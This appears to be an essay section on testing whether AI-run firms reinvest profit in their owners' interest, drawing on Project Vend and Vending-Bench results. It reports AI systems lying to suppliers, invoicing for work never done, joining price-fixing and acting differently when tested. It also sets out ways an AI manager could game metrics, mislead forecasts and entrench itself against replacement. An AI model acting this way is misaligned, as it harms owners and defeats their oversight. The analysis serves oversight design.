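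Andon Labs has since put AI systems in charge of larger businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that AI agents now hire staff, manage supplies and pass labor inspections with no human decision-maker. That seems a little too strong. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna, the shop's AI manager, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

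In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems have to think up a business as well as run it. Three leading models each started five online businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 of real money per business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
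| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money. Together they took in $826 and lost $2,742, so they must have spent about $3,570 and taken in about 23 cents for each dollar spent, not counting the cost of running the models. But 77 hours is far too short to judge a new business. The one with the highest revenue, which sold same-day funeral programs, also had the largest loss, and nobody can tell whether its advertising would have paid off with more time.

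Simulations allow longer tests. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The best made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or fell into loops from which it rarely recovered. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, bargain by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee, while some suppliers cheat it or go out of business. Its score is its final bank balance.

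GPT-6 Astra has the highest published average, $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports scores of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, about four times Astra's result.

These scores leave out the cost of running the models, which was $810 a year for Astra and $104 for Sol. Astra cost $706 more to run and earned $1,087 more, or $1.54 for each extra dollar spent. The one-dollar test measures this kind of marginal return, but the gap between the two scores is barely larger than Astra's margin of error of $1,074. Opus 5.5 cost $476 to run and earned less than Astra or Sol.

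AI systems have taken on more of the work at the companies that make them. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Success at research doesn't carry over to every job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

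### None of these systems decides on payout

A model in Vending-Bench 2 never has to choose between reinvesting money and returning it to an owner. It also has no reason to build anything lasting, because it is told that it will be judged only on its bank balance on the last day. A sensible model would therefore run down its stock as the year ended. An AI running a real firm would have no fixed end date, so it could always argue that the benefits of the money it retained were still to come.

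In Project Vend, people made the largest investment decision. Anthropic opened branches in New York and London before the business could reliably make a profit, because employees there felt left out. Likewise, when Claude leads a research project at Anthropic, it doesn't decide how much of the company's money goes into research.

The one-dollar test is harder to apply when a firm's AI chooses between retaining earnings and paying them out, or writes the recommendation that the directors approve. The arithmetic would be the same as at Berkshire, but each input would be weaker.

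### Owners who can give an order

The test assumes that the company has owners who could use the money elsewhere and can make the company pay it to them. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a human being, so an AI can't formally declare or refuse a dividend. It could still decide in practice if the directors always followed its advice.

The dismissal in San Francisco shows how human review might work and why it would be harder for a dividend decision. Anyone can check whether an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. To check a recommendation to keep $500 million for new data centers, the directors would need their own forecast of what the data centers will earn. If the firm had no human managers left, the directors might have nobody to prepare that forecast.

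The AI also has to identify who has the authority to give it orders. During Project Vend, the staff voted on a name for the AI chief executive. Anthropic reports that one employee convinced Claude, with no evidence, that their whole part of the organization had voted for a particular name. Claude then announced that the staff had elected a colleague, Mihir, as the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to retake control. An AI this easily misled could send a payout to the wrong person, while one that was too suspicious could treat a real order from the firm's owners as attempted fraud.

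Some AI-run firms may not have owners in the usual sense. If a nonprofit foundation held all the shares, the firm could create a great deal of value without any person having a claim on it. Someone would have to decide whom the money is for before applying the test, because the test can't determine this.

### Accounts and forecasts from the system under review

Companies have always supplied most of the figures their owners use to judge them, but many people usually handle those figures before the owners see them. A manager who wants to hide a bad investment has to persuade or deceive accountants, colleagues and auditors. In an AI-run firm, one system might choose the investment, record its cost, measure its results and write the case for keeping next year's profit.

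AI systems have so far produced some very poor records. In Project Vend, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash summed up less than 13 hours of trading as "$0 → $527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents!" That was harmless because nobody would believe it, but a plausible error is more dangerous. For example, in the original shop, Claude for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

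False sales could make a firm's accounts look healthy. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. One, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices, and none of the models earned any revenue. But companies often record a sale before the customer pays, so if Qwen had also kept the books, it could have reported sales of forty times its capital within three days.

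An auditor would probably catch invented customers, because auditors can contact customers to confirm what they owe. Forecasts are harder to check. If owners require a 9% return and a project will earn 7%, each dollar retained for it is worth 78 cents. An AI that forecasts 10% can make that dollar look worth $1.11, and the owners may not find out for years.

Having another AI check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. Anthropic added a second AI, Cash, to make Claude stricter with customers. Cash refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic noted that the two shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

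### Share prices and the five-year window

Measuring owner value by share price doesn't fully avoid relying on the firm's own figures, because the outside investors who set the price rely heavily on what the firm discloses. Say a firm retains $500 million and turns it into assets worth $300 million. If its reports lead investors to value those assets at $600 million, its market value will rise by $1.20 for each retained dollar instead of 60 cents.

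Owners normally discover such a mistake when the expected cash doesn't arrive. A firm that reinvests everything can delay that discovery for a long time, because nobody expects cash from it yet. Its AI can hide the mistake without lying, by describing successful projects in detail and failed ones briefly, as many human managers do. Many AI-run firms will also be private, like Andon Labs' shops, and have no daily share price.

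Buffett's test looks back over five years, which may be far too slow. If a firm invests $10 million in its first year and doubles the amount every year, it will have invested $310 million after five years, $240 million of it in the last two. By the time the owners get their first five-year result, the firm has already spent the money, and its newest investments have hardly had time to earn anything.

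The AI in charge may also change several times within the window. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than its predecessor but was the first GPT model it had seen lie to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 and refused to join price-fixing schemes that Opus 5 had joined. Owners who upgraded would have kept the same company name and accounts but changed the manager, so a good record under the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

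If owners apply the test over a few months, swings in share prices and delays in profit distort the result even more than they do over longer periods. When an AI makes decisions a hundred times faster than a human manager, the construction of a data center doesn't speed up in proportion, and its customers don't sign contracts any sooner.

### Computing power, data and models

An AI-run firm would probably turn much of its profit into computing equipment, data and AI models. Chips at least have a market price, but their value depends on how soon better ones replace them. A firm that buys $600 million of chips charges $100 million a year against its profit if it expects them to last six years, and $150 million if it expects four. An AI that keeps the accounts can add $50 million to reported yearly profit by choosing the longer life.

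Data and models are harder to value. A firm's customer records may be very useful to it, but privacy law may forbid selling them. A model that cost $50 million to train for the firm's own operations may be worth almost nothing to a buyer who can rent a better one.

These assets also make a decision to retain earnings hard to reverse. Suppose a firm has retained $1,000 million and holds it as $200 million in cash, $500 million in chips and $300 million in data and models, all at cost. If the owners closed the firm, the chips might sell for half their cost and the data and models for nothing, leaving $450 million. If the firm carried on and the AI's forecasts proved right, the same assets could be worth $2,000 million. The owners' estimate of a retained dollar's value therefore ranges from 45 cents to $2.00, and the higher figure depends on a forecast made by the same AI system that recommends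 continuing.

The AI itself runs on the computing power the firm buys. More of it might let the firm serve more customers, or it might only let the AI run more copies of itself on work that earns nothing. Both would appear in the accounts as equipment. The AI could also describe the purchase as necessary to stay competitive. The money would then count as restricted earnings, which the test doesn't cover.

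None of the small businesses tested so far had enough money for this to matter, but computing was already the largest cost in some of them. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, the seven models used around $2,800 of computing and spent only $360 on everything else, although almost all of them were idle for most of the three days.

### When the measure becomes a target

A measure can stop being useful once somebody tries to raise it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. For example, a school's exam results are a fair guide to its teaching until the school starts drilling pupils for the exam, which improves the results but may not improve the teaching.

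AI systems are especially prone to this because their developers train them to score well, and they try many ways to get a high score, including ones nobody intended. *Make Me a Million-Bench* ranks models by profit. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent very little while the other two lost more by trying. According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that Astra had won by calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. An owner might be grateful that Astra lost the least money, but the benchmark was meant to test whether it could run a business.

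Something similar happened with Seymour Cash. Anthropic wanted fewer discounts and giveaways, and under Cash the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price instead of part of it. As a result, the business improved much less than the figures Anthropic was watching.

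Pursuing a target can also lead AI systems to lie. Vending-Bench 2 tells each model that only its final bank balance counts. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about a fifth less than it really had. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had plainly invented the number, so simple mistakes don't explain these cases. But lying isn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra has the best result and never lied.

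If the owners of an AI-run firm told it to pass the one-dollar test, it might do so in ways that don't help them. The test divides the gain in market value by retained profit, so reducing retained profit improves the result. A firm that retains $100 million and creates $80 million of market value fails, with 80 cents on the dollar. If it can classify another $30 million of its spending as research, which counts as an expense, its retained profit falls to $70 million and it passes with $1.14. The owners have no more than they had before, and a little less if investors take the lower profit as bad news.

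Nobody has shown that an AI system running a company would deceive its shareholders in this way, and running a simulated vending machine is very different from running a listed company. Human managers can do the same things, and even Buffett replaced his yardstick after Berkshire failed it, though he was candid about it. But an AI may search more thoroughly for a flattering measure, since it could compare thousands of defensible combinations of accounting choices, periods and definitions and report the one with the best result.

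Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, placed only small orders, and finished 12th. Recognizing the test seems to have hurt its score, but if a model can tell when its owners are watching, they can't assume it acts the same way when they aren't.

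### Passing the test while people lose control

Even if a firm reported all its figures honestly, it could pass the one-dollar test every year while people steadily lost control of it. I know of no way to repair the test to meet this objection, because the test was never designed to measure human control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the argument about society as a whole. People have influence over the economy largely because companies need them as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers. As AI systems become better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, each company has a reason to replace its staff, and then its managers. A company that keeps people in charge for safety's sake will be slower and more expensive than its competitors, so it will either lose business to them or put AI in charge too.

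As wages shrink, people's spending guides less of what the economy produces. Companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to regain what they have lost. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in catastrophe even if AI's abilities improve gradually and no AI system is openly hostile.

Many of the steps toward AI systems running a firm would pass the one-dollar test. If a firm spends $10 million on AI systems that replace a layer of management and save $2 million a year, owners who require a 9% return get $2.22 of value for each dollar spent. The firm may also lose the last people who understand how it works and could tell the owners if something were wrong. That loss counts in the test only if investors expect it to reduce future profits.

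Investors might well expect that an AI running the firm could one day refuse to pay them. If they did, the shares would be worth much less, and the firm would fail. But most of their information would come from the firm itself, so they might not see the danger coming.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the account by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who are losing their jobs can still vote, strike and go to court for some time, and companies that replace their workers still need customers. Either could slow or stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues don't consider the outcome inevitable, and they call for regulation and international coordination to prevent it.

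If people still own the AI-run firms and can make them pay dividends, they keep an income and some control even when nobody needs their work. This works well for people with large shareholdings, as long as courts enforce their rights, but it does little for those who own no shares and live on their wages.

Results from real shops suggest that competition isn't yet forcing companies to hand over control to AI. A café whose AI costs as much as its sales doesn't threaten its competitors. The pressure is probably much stronger in software and AI research, where AI systems already do a large share of the work.

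### Failure without self-interest, and profit without benefit

An AI-run firm can also fail the test through incompetence rather than self-interest. Claude's first shop lost its owners' money mainly by being too generous to customers, which Anthropic traced to the model's training to be helpful. Claude gained nothing from selling metal cubes at a loss. An owner who saw only the falling balance could not have distinguished this from a deliberate attempt to expand at the owner's expense.

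Bad luck can also make a good manager fail the one-dollar test. Suppose a firm divides its retained profit equally among five independent projects, each with an even chance of returning $2.50 per dollar or nothing. These are good investments, since each dollar becomes $1.25 on average. But the firm fails the test if fewer than two projects succeed, which happens about 19% of the time. Owners who replaced the AI after every failure would therefore dismiss nearly one in five managers who had invested well.

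Finally, the one-dollar test measures value to shareholders, not value to society. In a version of Vending-Bench where several models compete at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing scheme in all six of its games. A real firm that did this and escaped punishment could easily pass the test, because its customers would pay higher prices and its profit would rise. A firm can also fail the test while benefiting the public. If it spends $10 million on research and gives the results away, it may save the public far more than that, but its owners lose the $10 million if its profit doesn't rise.

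## Telling reinvestment for owners from growth for its own sake

A firm that fails the one-dollar test may be wasting its owners' money, or it may have put the money into good projects that have not opened yet. Owners need other evidence to tell which is true. Two invented firms, Alder and Birch, show what that evidence might be and how an AI system could fake it. Their figures are illustrative.

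### Two firms with the same accounts

AI systems run both firms. Each starts with $1,000 million of capital and no debt, and earns $170 million in its first year and $230 million in its fifth. Each retains all its earnings, which total $1,000 million over the five years and double its capital. Both are private, so they have no share price, and their owners require a 9% return.

Yearly profit has risen by $60 million at each firm, or 6% of the money retained. Each retained dollar seems to be worth 67 cents by the r/i formula, so both firms fail the one-dollar test. Both annual reports also describe heavy spending on computing and several new ventures, and include a request for patience.

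Alder's AI invests for the owners. Its finished projects earn 15%, and the unfinished ones will earn the same once they open. Even after the $100 million it lost on ventures it closed, the retained money will eventually bring in $135 million a year. That is worth somewhat less than $1,500 million to the owners because they have to wait for it.

Birch's AI expands the firm whenever it can. The original business is excellent, but the AI puts most of the profit into ventures that earn 2% or 3%. Birch's $1,000 million will eventually bring in $70 million a year, an income stream worth $778 million. The owners of the two firms don't know any of this yet.

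### Returns on the newest money

The owners could start by asking for a list of projects, with the amount spent on each, the date of the spending, the profit after running costs and the expected opening date. The totals for each kind of project would look like this:

| $ million | Alder: spent | Alder: added yearly profit | Birch: spent | Birch: added yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original business | 100 | 15 | 200 | 50 |
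| New ventures, open | 300 | 45 | 300 | 10 |
| New ventures, closed down | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New ventures, not yet open | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 60 |

The open ventures earn 15% at Alder and about 3% at Birch. Owners should also include the closed ventures, which lowers Alder's figure to 11%, still above the required 9%. Segment reports would probably not have shown the difference.

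Birch's AI could defeat this check by charging the ventures' costs to the original business, as managers can in segment reports. If it moved $35 million of yearly computing costs, the ventures would appear to earn 15%, the same as Alder's, and the new money in the original business would appear to earn 7.5%.

The AI could also keep weak ventures in the "not yet open" row, which already holds half the money at each firm. The owners can make both tricks harder by fixing the opening date and the rule for sharing costs before they approve any spending.

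### Forecasts that an outsider keeps and scores

Before each project starts, the AI could give an outsider a dated forecast. For example, it might forecast a 70% chance that a warehouse will earn at least 9% of its cost in its third year. The outsider would later collect the result independently and score the forecast.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the result, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose each firm has ten projects old enough to score. Alder's AI gave each project a 70% chance and seven succeeded, for a score of 0.21. Birch's AI gave each a 90% chance and two succeeded, for a score of 0.65.

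But an accurate forecast can describe a bad investment. Birch's AI could have correctly predicted that its ventures would earn 3%, and the owners would still have lost two-thirds of the money. So the owners also have to turn down any project forecast to earn less than the required return. That gives the AI a reason to exaggerate its forecasts, and its score will drop only after it has spent the money. It could also choose due dates many years away, or meet a sales target by selling at a loss.

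Some investments are hard to judge even after the results come in. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, describe a manager who buys a company with a long-lived, growing income. Several years later, the board may still find it very hard to tell whether the manager paid 10% too much.

### Ventures the firm has stopped

Alder has closed four ventures and Birch has closed none, although most of Birch's are doing badly. Besides a list of closures, like the one Amazon gave its shareholders, the owners need to know what each venture cost, when it first missed its forecast, how long the firm then kept it going, and what happened to its computers and staff.

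Research on venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, suggests that this record is worth having. Guler, in *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, found that these firms differed significantly in their ability to end failing investments, but not in their ability to manage successful ones. Ending failing investments at the right time helped predict a firm's long-run performance. Firms with more experience and fewer spare resources seemed better at it, which is a bad sign for a company that builds up spare resources by retaining all its profit.

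Professional investors find this hard too. *Throwing good money after bad?* (Guler, 2007) examines the political and institutional influences that lead venture investors to keep funding failing investments, even when they have the experience and incentives to stop.

Birch could easily fake a record of discipline. It could start twenty ventures at $1 million each and close them all within a year, at a cost of only 2.5% of the $800 million it is putting into expansion. It could also close a large venture and give its computers to another, so that the firm never shrinks. The owners would catch both tricks by counting the money that closures free up for other uses or for payout, not the number of closures. But if they reward closures too eagerly, even an honest AI may abandon ventures that only needed another year.

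### Whether outsiders would fund the next project

Companies often pay dividends and raise new money at about the same time. Shareholders pay tax on the dividends and the company pays fees on the new money, so keeping the cash would seem cheaper. Frank Easterbrook, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tried to explain the practice in 1984. *Financing Payouts* (Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz, 2024) quotes his remark that the combination is "downright inexplicable".

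Goshen (1995), in *Shareholder Dividend Options*, describes Easterbrook's argument that a company paying out its cash has to return to the capital markets to fund its plans. Investors, bankers and underwriters then examine the company before they commit themselves. Managers who expect this scrutiny have less freedom to make poor investments. Jensen, in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argues that payouts also reduce the resources managers control.

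Retained profit lets a company invest without the scrutiny that comes with raising outside money. Goshen reports that American companies paid for about 75% of their new investment from internal cash between 1981 and 1991. Public companies sold new shares only once every 18.5 years on average.

He also describes a second study, which Baumol and his colleagues published in 1973 after other economists had attacked their low estimate of the return on retained earnings. This time they separated companies that had sold more than trivial amounts of new shares from those that hadn't. The companies that had sold shares earned 11.2% on retained earnings, close to the 12.3% they earned on the money from new shares. The others earned about zero on retained earnings. That fits Easterbrook's argument, though the companies that sold shares may have had better projects.

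More recent evidence shows that raising money doesn't always bring the right kind of scrutiny. Farre-Mensa and colleagues found that 43% of the American companies that made payouts from 1989 to 2019 also raised capital in the same year. Nearly all of this money was debt, and sales of new shares funded less than 3% of total payouts. The researchers attribute the borrowing mainly to taxes and to companies' wish to have more debt without using up their cash.

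Lenders mostly want to know whether they will get their money back. Birch earns $230 million a year and has no debt, so it could borrow $50 million without anyone looking closely at its ventures. Such scrutiny can also matter less when others already supervise the managers. *Agency costs and dividend payments* found that share price reactions to dividend announcements at American bank holding companies were unrelated to outside financing, and suggested that regulation already limits the managers.

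The owners should therefore ask whether outsiders would buy shares in the next project on its own, with no guarantee from the firm. Suppose each firm's next project costs $100 million and the firm offers a 30% stake for $30 million. Alder's project will earn $15 million a year. Outsiders might want a 13% return because they can't check everything, but they would still value the project at about $115 million and the stake at about $35 million, so they would buy. Birch's project will earn $2 million a year. At a required return of 9%, it is worth about $22 million and the stake less than $7 million, so outsiders who understood it would refuse.

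Young companies have long raised money this way. In a second article from 1984, *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare*, Easterbrook wrote that venture capital comes "with extensive strings". One is staging, in which investors provide money in rounds and decide each time whether to continue. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on them more often in industries with more research spending and fewer physical assets, where outsiders find it harder to judge a company. *The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing* (Tian, 2011) found that investors located farther from a company used more rounds, with less money in each and less time between them. The owners of an AI-run firm that holds mostly software and data also have good reason to provide money in rounds.

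Staging does less good if the same investors always make the decision. In an inside round, only existing investors put in money, while an outside round brings in at least one new investor. Broughman and Fried (2012), in *Do VCs Use Inside Rounds to Dilute Founders?*, studied 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 or 2004. They found that existing investors mostly used inside rounds to support companies that could not attract new money. These investors paid more, relative to the eventual sale price, than investors paid in outside rounds. Broughman and Fried had suspected that existing investors used inside rounds to buy shares too cheaply at the founders' expense.

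*Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) likewise reports that inside rounds lead to more failures, fewer stock market listings and lower returns. An outsider's refusal is therefore a warning, though it doesn't prove that a company is wasting money. The studies show that new investors can recognize weaker companies, but don't show that their scrutiny improves companies.

Birch's AI could get outsiders to invest by promising to buy back their stake at a profit, or by having Birch agree to buy everything the new project produces. It could also recruit an investor with another motive, such as a chipmaker that expects to sell chips to the project. In a boom, outsiders might invest without any of these tricks, as they did when they valued Webvan at about $8 billion.

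Good projects can also fail this check. Alder might have to reveal a trade secret to convince outsiders, or its project might be valuable only as part of the firm.

### Whether owners could sell or redirect what the firm has built

An AI could also expand a firm in ways that make the AI hard to replace. Shleifer and Vishny describe how human managers do this, using an imagined railroad with a lot of spare cash and a chief executive who runs railroads better than any available replacement. The owners would gain most from a dividend, but the chief executive upgrades the railroad, because a bigger railroad makes the owners depend more on that skill. On a smaller scale, a plant manager can always be in the middle of a project that nobody else could finish.

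Suppose the upgrade costs $100 million and adds $90 million to the railroad's value under the present chief executive, but only $60 million under the best replacement. The owners lose $10 million, and replacing the chief executive now costs them $30 million more than before. A chief executive who owns 5% of the shares loses $500,000 on them, but gains $3 million if he or she can bargain for even a tenth of that $30 million in pay or perks.

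An AI wouldn't ask for a salary, but an AI that pursued growth could use the same advantage to keep its position and budget. This could also happen without any plan, since an AI that writes software quickly without documenting it may leave the firm with systems that only that AI can operate.

To check for this, the owners need bids from independent buyers and a trial under different management. Suppose buyers offer $600 million for what Alder built with its $1,000 million, and $150 million for what Birch built. The owners then let another developer's model run one site at each firm for a month. Profit drops by 5% at Alder's site. Birch's site has to shut down on the second day because the new model can't operate its software.

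Birch's AI could prepare for the trial by keeping one site tidy and steering the owners toward it, so the owners should choose the site themselves. A low bid can have an innocent explanation, because specialized equipment often sells for far less than it cost even when it is earning well. A high bid doesn't show that the firm spent the money wisely, either. If Birch had bought office towers it didn't need, it could probably sell them for close to what it paid.

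Owners can also limit this kind of growth directly. Shleifer and Vishny argue that companies with plenty of cash have a reason to ration money to their divisions and to demand more than the market return on new projects, because division heads would otherwise use the money to entrench themselves. The owners of an AI-run firm could set a yearly spending limit and require a forecast return of 12% instead of 9%. They would lose some good projects that would have earned 10% or 11%.

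### Asking for the money

The most direct check is to ask for a payout. The owners need only have people with clear authority request it in writing, then see whether the money arrives. Suppose they ask each firm for $50 million. Alder's AI pays within a month and names the project it will cancel. Birch's AI replies that competition has made all its earnings restricted, and offers to review the request next year.

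Granting the request costs the owners money if the firm is honest. Alder would have turned the $50 million into $83 million, so its owners lose $33 million. Birch would have put its next $50 million into ventures earning 2%, which would be worth $11 million, so its owners gain $39 million if it pays the money out to them instead.

Owners learn much less from a payment than from a refusal. An AI that wanted to keep growing might hand over $50 million to protect its control of the other $2 billion. It might also borrow the money so that the firm wouldn't have to shrink. Many ordinary companies do this. Farre-Mensa and colleagues calculate that companies could not have made about 25% of all payouts, by value, without raising capital in the same year. The owners should therefore look at payout minus new borrowing. Birch's AI could even take the $50 million from the original business, where new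 money earns 25%, and truthfully report that the request had cost the owners a lot of money.

American shareholders usually can't force a payout. Goshen wrote in 1995 that no American court in the previous hundred years had ordered a listed company under its managers' control to raise its dividend. (He put the Ford case in a separate group, companies with few shareholders.) He also criticized Easterbrook's argument because managers who dislike the scrutiny can cut the dividend without shareholders being able to stop them. A long record of steady dividends discourages such a cut, since the share price would probably fall, but a new AI-run firm has no such record.

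Goshen proposed a law that would let each shareholder choose, once a year, how much of their share of the profit to take in cash and how much to leave in the company in exchange for new shares. If Birch earned $230 million and owners of 70% of the stock chose all cash, it would have to pay out $161 million. Goshen thought companies had not adopted the idea themselves mainly because shareholders would owe tax even on the profit they left in.

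Some investors in private companies negotiate the right to sell their shares back to the company. *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists?* found that these rights are stronger in funding rounds that include mutual funds, although the funds hold relatively few board seats. Investors who don't supervise a company closely may want an exit instead, but the paper links the rights to the funds' need for ready cash. The rights are also worth little if the company has already spent the money.

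A fixed end date makes the request automatic. Private equity and venture capital funds usually last about ten years, after which their managers have to sell the investments and return the money. But a deadline for investing can distort decisions. *Shadow Capital in Venture Financing* (2022) found that private equity funds were more likely to stray into startups after their usual investment period had passed, and when they held a lot of unspent money. An AI running a firm that had to return its unspent money on a certain date might likewise hurry to spend it.

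### How often the checks would be wrong

Suppose that 10% of firms like these are self-serving. Of the self-serving firms, 70% fail the one-dollar test, but so do 40% of the honest ones in their early years, because their projects have not opened yet. Among 1,000 firms, 70 of the 100 self-serving firms and 360 of the 900 honest firms fail. Only 70 of the 430 firms that fail are self-serving, so a firm that fails has about a 16% chance of being self-serving.

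The owners then apply a second, independent check to the flagged firms. It flags 60% of the self-serving firms and 10% of the honest ones, which leaves 42 self-serving firms and 36 honest ones. The probability that a firm flagged by both tests is self-serving is therefore 42/78, or about 54%. The second check catches a smaller share of self-serving firms than the first, but it provides much stronger evidence because it rarely flags an honest firm. A self-serving firm is six times as likely as an honest one to fail the second check, but only 1.75 times as likely to fail the one-dollar test.

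This calculation assumes that an honest firm that failed the first test still has only a 10% chance of failing the second. That won't be true if both tests use the same accounts. Suppose the second test is the return on reinvested capital, calculated from the same yearly profit. Alder's unfinished projects lower both results, so an honest firm that fails one test will probably fail the other. If the second test flags 80% of the 70 self-serving firms and 60% of the 360 honest ones, then 56 self-serving firms and 216 honest ones fail both. The probability that a firm is self-serving rises only from about 16% to about 21%, so the second failure gives the owners little new evidence.

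The one-dollar test misses 30 of the 100 self-serving firms. An independent check would catch 18 of those 30. But if the firms passed because the AI had falsified the accounts, a second check that relied on the same accounts would miss them too.

Project returns depend on the firm's own records. Forecast scores and closures do too, unless outsiders collect the results themselves. Outside investors risk their own money but rely on documents that the AI may have written. A payment into the owners' bank account and a trial under another model depend least on the AI's reports, although the AI can still prepare for either.

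The owners can use these probabilities to decide whether to demand the $50 million. They gain $39 million if the firm is like Birch and lose $33 million if it is like Alder, so the demand pays on average only if the probability that the firm is self-serving is above 46%. After one failed test, that probability is 16%, and the owners would lose about $22 million on average. After two independent failures, it is 54%, and they would gain about $6 million. An honest firm can reduce the loss by raising outside money for the project it would otherwise cancel.

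Waiting for better evidence can also hurt owners. Alder will start to pass the one-dollar test as its projects open. But if the firm is really Birch and puts its $230 million of yearly profit into ventures earning 2%, the owners lose about $180 million for each year they wait. Requiring two failures before acting also misses 58 of the 100 self-serving firms.

The 10% starting figure is an assumption, because nobody knows how many AI-run firms would be self-serving. If 1% of them were, a firm that failed both independent checks would have only about a 10% chance of being self-serving, and demanding the money would usually be a mistake. If 30% were, the chance would be about 82%.
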